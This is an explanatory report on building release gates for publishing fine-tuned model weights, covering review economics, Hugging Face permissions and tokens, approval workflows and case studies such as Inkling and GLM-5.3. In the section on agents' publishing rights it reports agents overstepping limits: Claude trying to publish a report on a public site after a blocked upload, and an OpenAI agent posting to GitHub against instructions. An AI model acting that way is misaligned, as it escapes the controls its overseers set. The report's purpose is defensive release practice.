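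The small team could use the same approach for routine work. It might approve in advance all translation adapters that start from one named base model, use public texts and keep the same training settings. The software would then publish any adapter that fits this description and passes the tests. The team would still decide what to publish, but by approving a rule rather than particular weights.

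A class of models can change gradually without anyone noticing. Each month's support assistant may be trained on messages much like last month's, but after a year the data may include medical complaints that the original model wasn't trained on. If the software compares each model with the previous one, it may never flag the change. It should compare new models with the one people originally approved, and the approval should expire after a set time.

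### Errors and hours for 200 models

Suppose that 2 per cent of the small team's 200 models a year are unacceptable, which makes 4 bad models. If *t* is the share of bad models that the tests catch, and *r* is the share of the remaining ones that a reviewer catches, the expected number of bad models published is

4 × (1 − t) × (1 − r)

Tests that catch 75 per cent of bad models let one through each year. An independent reviewer who catches half of what the tests miss reduces this to one every two years. A reviewer who only reads the test scores catches none of these models, because they all passed. Reviewing all 200 models at two hours each takes 400 hours a year.

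| Arrangement | Bad models published a year | Review hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| No tests or review | 4 | 0 |
| Tests only | 1 | 0 |
| Tests, then a reviewer who reads only the score | 1 | However long the reading takes |
| Tests, then a reviewer who catches 5% of what they miss | 0.95 | 400 |
| Tests, then a reviewer who catches 50% of what they miss | 0.5 | 400 |
| Better tests that catch 87.5% | 0.5 | 0, plus the work of improving the tests |

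The 5 per cent figure comes from the overlap in Anthropic's experiment and is probably too low for a careful reviewer with two hours. The value of review depends heavily on this figure, because the team spends 8,000 hours for each bad release it prevents if the reviewer catches 5 per cent of what the tests miss, but 800 if the reviewer catches half.

Spending 800 hours to stop one bad release makes no sense for a translation model, but it may well be worth it to keep customers' home addresses off the internet. The team can prevent far more bad releases per hour by choosing which models to review. Suppose 20 of the 200 models use private, medical or security data, and 3 of the 4 bad models are among them. Reviewing only those 20 takes 40 hours and prevents an average of 0.375 bad releases, which works out to about 107 hours per release prevented. Reviewing the other 180 takes 360 hours and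 prevents an average of 0.125, or 2,880 hours per release prevented.

The team could instead spend the 400 hours on better tests. If that raised the catch rate from 75 to 87.5 per cent, it would prevent as many bad releases as the reviewer, and much of the benefit would continue in later years. This is probably the best argument against reviewing every model by hand. It is weaker for harms that nobody has thought of yet, because the team can't write tests for them. If a reviewer finds one, the team can then add a test for it, as OpenAI did with sycophancy.

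Reviewers also reject good models. With the earlier benefit of 100 per good model and loss of 1,000 per bad one, preventing half a bad release a year saves 500. If the reviewer also rejects 5 per cent of the 196 good models, the team loses about 980. Under these assumptions, review does more harm than good if the reviewer permanently rejects more than about 2.6 per cent of the good models. Sending a doubtful model back for another test does much less harm than rejecting it outright.

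### Tests that can block, people who can publish

The team could combine the two by publishing a model only if it passes the automatic tests and a person approves it.

npm, a registry of software packages for JavaScript, already offers a rule of this kind. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced in May 2026 that developers can have an automated pipeline upload a new version to a queue, where it stays until a human maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, a maintainer can approve up to 100 versions in one batch, but the approve button stays disabled until automated validation of all of them has finished.

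If a team requires human approval, a model should stay private when nobody responds. This rule suits irreversible releases because most failures then leave the model unpublished. If the reviewer is ill or the test server crashes, the team usually loses a few days. If the software instead published every passing model unless someone objected within 48 hours, the reviewer's illness would put an unreviewed model online. Irreversibility therefore affects how to arrange human approval, even though it doesn't show that approval is necessary.

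The rule doesn't make the reviewer any more attentive. With batches of 100, someone could approve all 200 of the team's models in two steps without opening any of them. The team could have the reviewer try each model and write down an opinion before seeing the test results. This should make it harder for the reviewer to copy those results, and it gives the team a record of how often the reviewer finds something the tests missed.

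Tests that can block models will also block some good ones. If 5 per cent of the 196 good models fail by mistake, about 10 a year will go unpublished. An override button would let people publish them, but people tend to use such buttons for convenience. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. It is safer to have someone correct the faulty test and rerun it, so that the correction applies to later models too.

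A person can approve routine models as a class. In the example, a person would examine each of the 20 high-stakes models, while the translation adapters would be published under a rule that someone has approved and reviews from time to time. This keeps most of the benefit of human review for about a tenth of the hours.

### Publishing rights for AI agents

AI agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out steps, can now fine-tune models and upload them. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) shows how to do this with coding agents such as Claude Code. The user supplies an access token that lets the job create a repository on the Hub. Before training, the agent shows the hardware, cost and repository name, explains that it will upload the model automatically, and asks for approval. The user therefore approves the job before the model exists, and the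 agent doesn't ask again when training ends. In the comments, two readers asked whether the model would be public or private.

Hugging Face's example training run takes about 20 minutes and costs about $0.30. At that price, training 200 small models would cost $60, but reviewing them at two hours each would take 400 hours. If agents make models this cheaply, a team will have to either leave most of them in private storage or approve them by class instead of individually.

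Unlike the scripts that teams already use, an agent with publishing rights can choose new steps when something goes wrong. It can therefore matter which program runs the upload command, even if the model belongs to an approved class and has passed its tests. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The auto mode classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. In July 2026, OpenAI said that an agent running on one of its internal models had posted to public GitHub against its instructions.

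Telling an agent not to publish is therefore not enough. The team can let it upload models to private storage and request publication, while a person or a fixed script holds the credentials needed to make them public. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because an agent may find other credentials or another site. This separation also keeps one agent from training, judging and releasing a model on its own. DORA notes that regulations commonly require someone other than the author to approve a software change, for much the same reason.

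Agents may be more useful as an additional test. The AI classifier in Anthropic's experiment stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. An AI reviewer that can only block a model may delay or withhold something useful, but it can't put weights online by mistake. If it can also approve models, it can make mistakes that can't be undone. A reviewer built on the same base model as the one it is judging may also overlook the same faults.

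## How a release gate is built

A release gate has to tie a decision to particular files. If a reviewer approves a model on Tuesday and a script uploads whatever is in the output folder on Friday, the public may get weights that nobody reviewed.

### One model's route through the gate

Suppose the small team wants to publish the adapter for its support assistant. The team has removed customers' names and addresses from the 8,000 training messages, retrained the model and saved the files in private storage.

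The team first copies the files to a folder that the training job can't change. It then calculates a *hash* of each file, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The team lists the hashes in a *manifest*, and the hash of the manifest identifies the whole release.

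The manifest should cover every file that users will download, because the configuration and the template that formats conversations can also change the model's answers. For an adapter, it should name the exact version of the base model. On Hugging Face, a commit hash identifies one saved state of a repository, and the Transformers library can load a model by that hash. Branch and tag names are less reliable because the files they refer to can change. The branch `main` refers to the latest upload, and Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* describes functions that let a user delete a tag such as `v1.0` and recreate it on different files.

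Next, software runs the automatic checks on the frozen copy. For the support assistant, these would test refusals, check the licence and try to extract customer details. The software should also look for files that don't belong, such as a training log containing raw messages. A model that fails a check goes back to the training team.

If the model passes, the team assembles the evidence for a reviewer. Commey lists the minimum that a release committee should collect:

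- which groups could get a substitute elsewhere
- the results of malicious fine-tuning
- who would newly gain the capability
- how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users
- what the worst cases look like

For a support assistant, most of these need only a sentence or two. The team should spend its time on the training data and the extraction tests instead.

The reviewer should be someone who didn't train the model and doesn't depend on its launch. This may be hard to arrange in a team of five, but two teams could review each other's high-stakes models. The reviewer should load the frozen files rather than use the training team's demo, which may run a different checkpoint or include a filter that doesn't come with the downloaded weights.

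Suppose the reviewer poses as an angry customer and the assistant gives out an employee's private mobile number. The automatic tests had checked only for customers' details. The reviewer sends the model back, and the team cleans the data again, adds a test for staff details and retrains. The new weights have new hashes, so the second candidate goes through the whole gate again. This time the reviewer approves it and records the decision.

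A script then recalculates the approved files' hashes, compares them with the approved manifest and stops if anything differs or there is an extra file. Otherwise it uploads the files to a new public repository, downloads them again and repeats the comparison.

Copying only the approved files into a new public repository keeps the private repository's history private. Switching the existing repository to public would be easier, since it takes a single function call, but it would also publish that history. Anyone could then download the first candidate, which gives out the mobile number.

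After publication, somebody has to read the comments on the model's page and answer reports of problems. The team can't see how people use the copies they download, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest indirect signals in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, including public derivatives of the model and patterns of misuse on comparable hosted models. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, produced the framework together. For the support assistant, a monthly search for derivatives and a working contact address are probably enough.

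### The decision record

Commey proposes a release memorandum that names the period the decision covers and the groups it affects. For each group, the memorandum estimates the chance of access with and without the release. It also gives the evidence for how readily each group would turn access into harm or protection, and says what would reopen the decision. Combined with the technical details, the support assistant's record might look like this:

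| Entry | Content for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Files | Hash of the manifest and commit hash of the base model |
| Decision and reasons | Publish, because the extraction tests found no personal details and the base model is already public |
| People | Who trained the model, who reviewed it and who approved it |
| Period | One year |
| Groups affected | Customers and staff in the training data, businesses that want a support assistant, fraudsters |
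| Access without release | Everyone has the base model, and nobody outside has the messages |
| Evidence of harm and benefit | Extraction tests, the reviewer's notes, a comparison of phishing emails with the base model's |
| Reopen if | Anyone reports a real person's details in the output |

Much of this will be guesswork, and a small team gains little from writing "37 per cent" when it means "probably not". But writing guesses down lets the team check them later, which rarely happens with remarks made in a meeting. If the team wrote that nobody outside could build an equivalent within a year and one appears after two months, it can see that it misjudged how quickly others could catch up.

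The record is also useful for rejected models. Without it, a colleague may find the first support assistant in storage six months later, see that it passed the automatic tests, and submit it again.

### Five decisions and what reopens them

A release gate can offer reviewers more choices than "yes" and "no". A reviewer with only those two may approve a doubtful model because a permanent rejection seems too harsh.

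| Decision | When it fits | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The added risk is acceptable even if others retrain the model | People remove safeguards that the decision relied on, or it becomes much cheaper to run the model |
| Publish behind an access gate | Certain people need the weights, and the team could live with a leak | An ungated copy appears, or recipients fail to deploy the protections they promised |
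| Host only | The service is useful, but public weights would add too much risk | Another developer publishes equivalent weights |
| Test further | A particular result could change the decision | The result arrives, or the deadline for it passes |
| Withhold | The risk is too high even for a hosted service | An equivalent model becomes public, or the team removes the cause and trains a new model |

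The table adapts Commey's four triggers for a fresh review: new foreign weights, a material fall in the cost of running models, observed removal of safeguards, and failure to deploy promised protections. Commey wants each of them to prompt a review before the next generation of models. New foreign weights usually strengthen the case for publishing a withheld model, because publication then adds less to what is already available, but defenders' failure to deploy their protections is a reason to keep the model private for longer.

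A fall in running costs can undermine an earlier decision to publish. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. A developer might decide to release such a model partly because few criminals have that hardware. Commey cites estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of what one long simulated cyber-attack costs at advertised prices: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates show how widely the cost of similar work can vary between models at one time, but not how it changes over time.

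Decisions to withhold can also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in its tests from January to September 2025. If a team hosts a security model because nothing similar is public, it should probably review that decision within six months.

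A review can at least partly reverse every decision except full publication. After full publication, it can still lead the team to warn users and change the rule for the next model. A decision to "test further" needs a deadline and a named test, or it becomes a way to withhold a model without giving a reason.

### What makes approval binding

Approval is only advice if the training job can publish without it. A binding gate needs three rules:

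1. The training job's credential can't write to any public repository.
2. An approval applies to one manifest hash.
3. Changed files need a fresh approval.

The third rule can be irritating because correcting a spelling mistake in the model card changes its hash, which means repeating a two-hour review. To avoid this, the team can keep a separate manifest for documentation and let one colleague approve changes to it, as long as the licence and the weights stay under the full rule. A compressed copy of the model needs fresh approval because its weights have changed, but the reviewer can reuse most of the evidence.

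Many organisations already have software with an approval step. SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running models, includes a registry that gives each model version a status of pending manual approval, approved or rejected. SageMaker will deploy only approved versions from the registry, and a team can set up deployment to start when the status changes. But a training pipeline with enough permissions can register its own model as approved. The status also has no effect on uploads to Hugging Face, so a team using the registry for public releases has to make its promotion script check the status before uploading.

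GitHub can run that script in a job attached to an *environment*, a named deployment target with its own rules. According to the documentation of xcookie, a tool for setting up Python projects, an environment can require manual approval and limit which branches or tags may deploy. If the team names required reviewers, GitHub pauses the job until one of them approves it. The team can also stop people from approving jobs they started, and it should turn off the option that lets administrators skip the rules.

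Approval in GitHub applies to a run of the script and isn't tied to specific weights. The team therefore has to show the reviewer the manifest hash as part of the job and have the script upload only files that match it. Otherwise someone could swap the files between the approval and the upload.

### Roles, tokens and visibility on Hugging Face

Hugging Face offers most of the tools needed to separate training from publishing, but several have gaps that matter for a release gate. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* describes four roles for members of an organisation account. Members with the `read` role can only view repositories. A `contributor` can also create repositories, and can change only those. Members with the `write` role can change any of the organisation's repositories, and an `admin` can also manage members.

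A training job with the `contributor` role can publish a model by creating a repository and uploading to it if the organisation makes new repositories public by default. The `write` role is broader. Hugging Face lets anyone with write access to a repository change its settings, normally including whether it is public or private, so a person who can upload to a private repository can usually also publish it.

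The "private only" setting on paid plans closes this gap by making all new repositories private and letting only an organisation's admins change their visibility. It doesn't help if the training job can already write to a public repository, because uploading new weights there publishes them without a visibility change.

The team should therefore keep private and public repositories apart. It can use one organisation set to private only and another for public models, in which the training accounts have no role. A team that prefers a single organisation can use the *resource groups* described in Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* to give members different rights over different sets of repositories. This arrangement is easier to undo by accident, because admins can move a repository from one group to another, and an auto-join option can add every member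 to a group with whatever role the admin has chosen, including `write`.

Programs log in with access tokens instead of passwords. A `write` token lets a program write to every repository the token's owner can write to. So if the lead developer creates one for a training job, the job can upload to the public repositories too. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* recommends using a separate token for each purpose and, in production, using only *fine-grained* tokens, which can be limited to a specific model.

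Organisations on paid plans can also reject every token that an administrator hasn't approved. However, according to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, tokens that administrators create for themselves are approved automatically, and nobody is notified. If the person who runs the training jobs is also an administrator, which is common in a small team, this check won't stop the token most likely to cause trouble.

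Since June 2026, teams have been able to publish models to Hugging Face from automated jobs on GitHub, GitLab and other systems without storing a token (Hugging Face, *Changelog*, 2026). Under this arrangement, called *trusted publishing*, the team tells Hugging Face which job to trust. At the start of each run, the job proves its identity and receives a short-lived token for a particular repository, so a copy left on a training machine would soon stop working.

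PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, had introduced the method in *Introducing Trusted Publishers* (2023). Its security advice also applies to models. PyPI warns that a weakness in a trusted workflow can be as bad as a stolen credential, and advises developers to keep anyone who shouldn't have the token from starting the workflow. On GitHub, any workflow in a code repository can request proof of identity if it has the right permission, so if the hub trusts the whole repository, a developer could add a second workflow that skips the review. It is safer to trust one workflow file, as GitHub's instructions for PyPI do, and to require approval for changes to it.

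The small team could use these parts to control the release of its 200 models a year. Training jobs would hold fine-grained tokens for the private organisation. The promotion workflow could read from the private organisation and write to the public one, but each run would wait for approval from a reviewer, who would have no upload token. To publish an unreviewed model, a staff member would have to get hold of an administrator's account, change the workflow or persuade the reviewer to approve it.

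Withdrawing a model should be easier than publishing one, since the team can put it back after a false alarm. Hugging Face uses the same permission for making a repository private and making it public, so the team could write a small script that holds the permission but only ever makes repositories private, then let everyone run it.

### Access gates after publication

If the team decides to publish behind an access gate, it turns on access requests for the repository. People who want the files must share their username and email address. The team can also ask them to accept terms, and it can download a list of those who have access.

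Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes gates on whole groups of models. Approval is automatic unless the owner chooses manual review, so by default anyone who agrees to share their contact details gets the files at once. This screens nobody, but it gives the team a list of people to warn if the model turns out to have a fault.

With manual review, each request waits until someone accepts or rejects it. This work is ongoing, whereas the model itself is reviewed once. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user had been waiting "a while" for access to several of Meta's Llama models. The reply suggested getting an ungated copy that another account had uploaded.

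Another risk of group gates is that approving a user for one model in a collection gives them access to all the others, including any the team adds later. Someone the team approved for a translation adapter in March could download a security model in October without a new request. Models with different risks therefore belong in different collections.

The team can reject a user even after accepting them. The user then can't download the files again or make another request, but they can still use and share their copy. If each recipient independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the weights within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with 10 recipients and about 39 per cent with 100. If a team gives hundreds of strangers access, the weights will probably become public.

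### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework of Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones by risk and ties a release decision to each.

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if others remove the safeguards or retrain the model for harm | Full publication, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and the hosting platforms | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, an access gate, or hosting while the evaluation continues |
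| Red | The model crosses a "red line" in an area such as biological threats or cyber-attacks | Suspended until a new evaluation |

The condition for green also covers what others could turn the model into, so a model that refuses every dangerous request can still fall outside the green zone if it would be dangerous without its refusals. If a model turns out, after publication, to belong in the red zone, the framework can only leave the response to hosting platforms and defenders.

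Tse and colleagues assign a model to a zone by considering four things together: where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after retraining, and how well society could withstand the harm. They deliberately give no separate test for each. This leaves room for judgement about unusual cases, but two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. A team that borrows the scheme should record a few past decisions as examples for its reviewers.

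The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to weights because the developer can't check users or filter requests after publication. For weights, yellow therefore mostly means delaying or restricting access. The framework's example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through a hosted service, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so the example shows that a company can follow the steps, but not that following them identifies dangerous models.

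Both organisations intend the framework for models near the current frontier. For models well below the frontier, they recommend lighter measures, such as a simplified evaluation. The zones also don't cover leaks of personal data from the training set, a risk that matters to the small team but appears in neither the list of misuse risks nor the list of accidents. A weak model trained on private messages could be green under the framework and still reveal someone's home address.

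### Which fine-tuned models can use a standing approval

Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests after a material change in a model's training data, post-training methods, architecture, ability to use tools or act as an agent, or release method. They don't discuss approving a class of models in advance, but their list is a good basis for deciding when such an approval should stop applying.

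Taken literally, it would rule out standing approvals altogether, since every new fine-tuned model has new training data or new settings. The word "material" has to do a lot of work. The small team could define it in advance:

| Change | Covered by the standing approval | Needs a person's review |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Newer texts from public sources already on a list | Customer messages, medical records, data from strangers |
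| Post-training method | The same method with settings in an agreed range | A switch from imitating example answers to reinforcement learning |
| Architecture | The same adapter design on the same base model | A new base model, or a merger of two models |
| Tools and agents | None | Training the model to browse, run code or issue refunds |
| Release mode | Publication of an adapter whose base is already public | Publication of a model that has only been hosted |

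A model would qualify only if it stays in the middle column on every row, clearly belongs in the green zone and passes the automatic tests. Most of the team's translation adapters would probably qualify. A retrained support assistant would not, because each month's customer messages may contain new private information. A person would still review the 20 high-stakes models and any routine model that had changed in one of these ways.

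Software can check most of these conditions by comparing the base model's commit hash with the approved one, looking up each data source on the list and reading the training settings. A person should open a few of the datasets every month, because software can't confirm that a dataset's label is accurate.

Each approval still covers particular files when the software publishes an adapter under a standing approval, because the software writes a decision record with the manifest hash and the version of the rule it applied. Every public model then has a record, and if the rule turns out to be faulty, the team can find every model published under it.

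### How gates fail

A gate often fails because someone took a shortcut for a good reason. Suppose the promotion workflow breaks on a Friday and the lead developer logs in to Hugging Face on the training machine to upload an approved model by hand. The login saves a token with full write access. From then on, every training job on that machine can publish to the public organisation. The team can prevent this by keeping publishing credentials off training machines, even in an emergency.

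If five people share a token, the team can't tell from the hub's history which of them uploaded a model, and it may put off cancelling the token because so much depends on it. Enterprise customers can avoid tying automated jobs to one person's account by creating *service accounts*, which belong to the organisation. If a token leaks, Hugging Face lets anyone who finds it cancel it. Cancelling it stops further use, but someone may already have copied the private models.

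Urgent exceptions are harder to rule out because some are justified. A published model may have a serious fault, and the team may want to replace it the same afternoon. It helps to separate withdrawing the model from replacing it. The team can withdraw the faulty model immediately without approval, which usually makes the replacement less urgent. If the replacement can't wait, perhaps because a hospital relies on the model, the team can use a shorter list of tests written in advance. A second person should still approve the release, and the record should mark it as an exception so that someone can count exceptions later. If there are two a month rather than two a year, the team is no longer reserving the shorter list for emergencies and has in effect added a second, weaker gate.

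Pressure to launch affects the reviewer rather than the software, because a reviewer who works for the company knows which decision it prefers. Commey explains that a developer may publish more than is good for society because open weights can attract users, set a technical standard and make a competitor's product less valuable, while other people are harmed by misuse. A company that sells hosted access may have the opposite incentive and withhold models that it would be better to share.

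Finishing the review before anyone announces a launch date is more useful than asking reviewers to be brave, because a rejection then causes a delay of a few days instead of a public embarrassment. Reviewers should report to someone other than the head of the product. A senior manager who overrules them should have to sign the decision record and give reasons, so that the record doesn't show the reviewers approving a model they had rejected.

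Finally, one person may switch a private repository to public, by mistake or because they think the review is taking too long. Anyone with write access can do this on a plan without the private-only setting, and any of the organisation's admins can do it even with the setting. The team can reduce the number of admins to two, but with only one it would risk being locked out of its own account.

The team can't prevent every such case, so it should also look for them. A script can regularly list all the team's public repositories, compare the files with the decision records and make any repository without a record private. For the earlier example model, with 200 downloads a year, the chance that someone has copied it is about 2 per cent after an hour and 42 per cent after a day, so the script should run often. For a popular model, even an hourly check will usually come too late.

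## How developers decide what goes onto public hubs

A few large developers have a named group that reviews open-weight releases. Other companies run serious tests but don't say who weighs the results, and most small publishers decide alone. WizardLM-2 showed that companies don't always follow their own rules, so a developer's handling of a particular model is usually better evidence than its written policy.

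### OpenAI, from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 set an early precedent for holding back weights. The company withheld the full version in February because it feared misuse. In August, two recent graduates published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves, so people could largely get elsewhere what OpenAI was still withholding. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

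OpenAI delayed gpt-oss twice in 2025, first for product reasons and then for safety. In June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the release to later in the summer because the research team had done something unexpected that he thought would be worth the wait. In July, he postponed it again so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

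The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case tests. Under the OpenAI framework then in force, the group made recommendations, the company's leadership accepted or rejected them, and a committee of the board oversaw the decisions. Outside experts, who could not block the release, made 22 recommendations about the test method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the experts considered most urgent.

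Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI judged the model against a standard that keeps changing, under its own rules and without external oversight. This is a fair criticism of the decision but a less fair one of the evidence, since OpenAI published its method and many of its scores. OpenAI's committee could hold back only OpenAI's model, and Özcan and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

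### Inkling

Thinking Machines, an AI company led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, published its first model in July 2026. According to Willison's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and an Apache 2.0 licence. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* that the full weights were on Hugging Face at launch. The company held back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing that model.

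According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, neither model was among the most capable available, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, since the model handles images and sound as well as text and is easy to customise.

The internal tests had three parts. The first measured the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of harmful requests, including some in which the model could use tools. For the third, testers paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Such pairs also show whether a model refuses harmless requests. Thinking Machines reports that both models performed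 in line with other open-weight models in all three parts.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that would break the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested how it treats vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity.
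- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

Thinking Machines says the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what people could already do with open-weight models. Where the concern was safeguards, it says the testers didn't find them meaningfully weaker than those of such models.

That second comparison can be easy to pass, since a new model that helps attackers may still be no worse than its rivals. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber-attacks. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June.

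Thinking Machines doesn't rely on Inkling's refusals, because anyone with the weights can train them away. It made versions of both models that comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions offered no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes only removing refusals. OpenAI, by contrast, had also trained gpt-oss further in biology and hacking. A determined attacker might do the same with Inkling, which Thinking Machines promotes as a base for customisation.

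The conclusion that release was "not likely to add material risk" is plausible for a model behind the frontier, but it is hard to check because Thinking Machines' explanation contains no scores. Willison also found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from US laboratories, and the training data documentation even shorter. The company presents the decision as its own and names no person or committee that made it.

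For future models, Thinking Machines describes several stages through which it could widen access. It might start with hosted access for a small group, then open a monitored service to everyone, and perhaps publish the weights later. Customers could also fine-tune a model on the company's servers through its product Tinker, without receiving the weights. The company released Inkling's weights at the same time as it made the model available on Tinker, so the public didn't have a hosted-only stage first. This didn't break the policy, because the company treats the stages as options. But it hasn't yet shown how it would apply them to a model it considers risky.

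The company acknowledges that it has a framework rather than a complete release standard. It still has to settle:

- what evidence justifies moving from one stage to the next
- how uncertainty should affect that decision
- which changes in capability or accessibility should pause the process
- how to measure whether defenders are ready

Thinking Machines plans to publish access criteria and stop conditions later. Without them, the standard of "the most open option the evidence supports" could justify quite different decisions about the same model. The company also has a business reason to prefer openness, since a popular open-weight model can bring customers to Tinker.

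### What Z.AI found in GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after a safety evaluation and further hardening. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI and Z.AI co-wrote the release framework with green, yellow and red zones.

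GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI's model card on Hugging Face, every improvement came from further training after the base model was finished. So GLM-5.3 is a fine-tuned model, though its fine-tuning was on a much larger scale than a small team could afford.

Z.AI reported these results from three tests. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known software flaws and confirm that they are real. ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure progress in turning flaws into working attacks.

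| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

Mythos 5 is Anthropic's restricted model for vetted organisations. The Standard attributes the figures in the last column to Mythos 5, while Z.AI's card lists the same numbers under Fable 5, the version with safeguards. Nobody had independently verified the results when The Standard reported them.

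The 0.7-point lead on CyberGym could easily be chance. Z.AI ran the 1,507-task test once, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3's score alone. The gains in building attacks are too large to be chance, but their size is easy to misread. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so a score of 54.4 per cent doesn't mean that the model completed 54.4 per cent of the attacks. Z.AI also combined what the model achieved over three attempts at each task. It adjusted the ExploitGym time limits for how fast each model produces text, so they don't correspond to actual hours.

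The marginal risk of publishing GLM-5.3's weights depends mainly on how it compares with Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. GLM-5.3 was only 4.5 points better at finding flaws, but it scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench and solved nearly three times as many ExploitGym tasks within the shorter limit. Publication would therefore add more to people's ability to attack software than to their ability to find flaws in it.

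It's less clear how much this matters in practice. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that US and UK government testers found Kimi K3 unable to run code of its choice on any of ExploitBench's 41 targets. With their safeguards off, the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 targets. CAISI describes its Kimi K3 results as preliminary. GLM-5.3 falls somewhere between these models, but its average score doesn't show how often it completed an attack.

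Z.AI seems to have been surprised by GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company deliberately had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. The model card calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Both accounts can be true if, as the DeepLearning.AI article explains, Z.AI trained the model to find flaws and it improved at exploiting them far more than the company had intended. A developer that relied on tests of GLM-5.2 would have missed this improvement, even though the two models share the same base model.

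### The delay and the release

Z.AI first gave access to selected security partners in controlled environments. It said it would widen access gradually and keep the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Others seem to have gained access soon afterward. SemiAnalysis cites an independent benchmark result for the model from 18 August, four days after the announcement. DeepLearning.AI's article, written while the weights were still private, lists subscriptions from $18 a month.

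Z.AI added three kinds of protection: filters that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training carries over to the downloaded weights, and Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it couldn't control how people used or modified them.

The promised date was around 28 August. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian IT company noze, dates the release to 25 August, about three days early. noze had found no GLM-5.3 weights under Z.AI's account on 18 August and examined the published files on 2 September, so the weights appeared between those dates. The exact day is less certain because Z.AI's model card gives no release date and a Hugging Face repository can exist privately before it becomes public. If the 25 August date is right, the delay lasted 11 days.

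GLM-5.3's licence is close to the permissive MIT licence but adds one condition. A company that sells access to hosted models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, must pass a Z.AI security review before using the model commercially. Z.AI decides what the review involves, which gives it some influence over the largest hosting companies, but the requirement won't stop criminals because they will ignore it.

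### What the delay is known to have changed

Very little is known about the effect of the delay. Z.AI's model card has detailed cyber scores and test settings, but no results from the safety evaluation, no description of the hardening and no name of anyone who approved the release. Its scores on the three cyber tests match those announced on 14 August, so either the hardening left these abilities intact or Z.AI didn't repeat the tests on the final weights.

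The hardening may have changed the model's refusals. One user complained that the published model refused more than GLM-5.2, and another replied that this isn't an issue for an open-weight model. Neither compared the weights from before and after the delay, so the extra refusals may predate the hardening.

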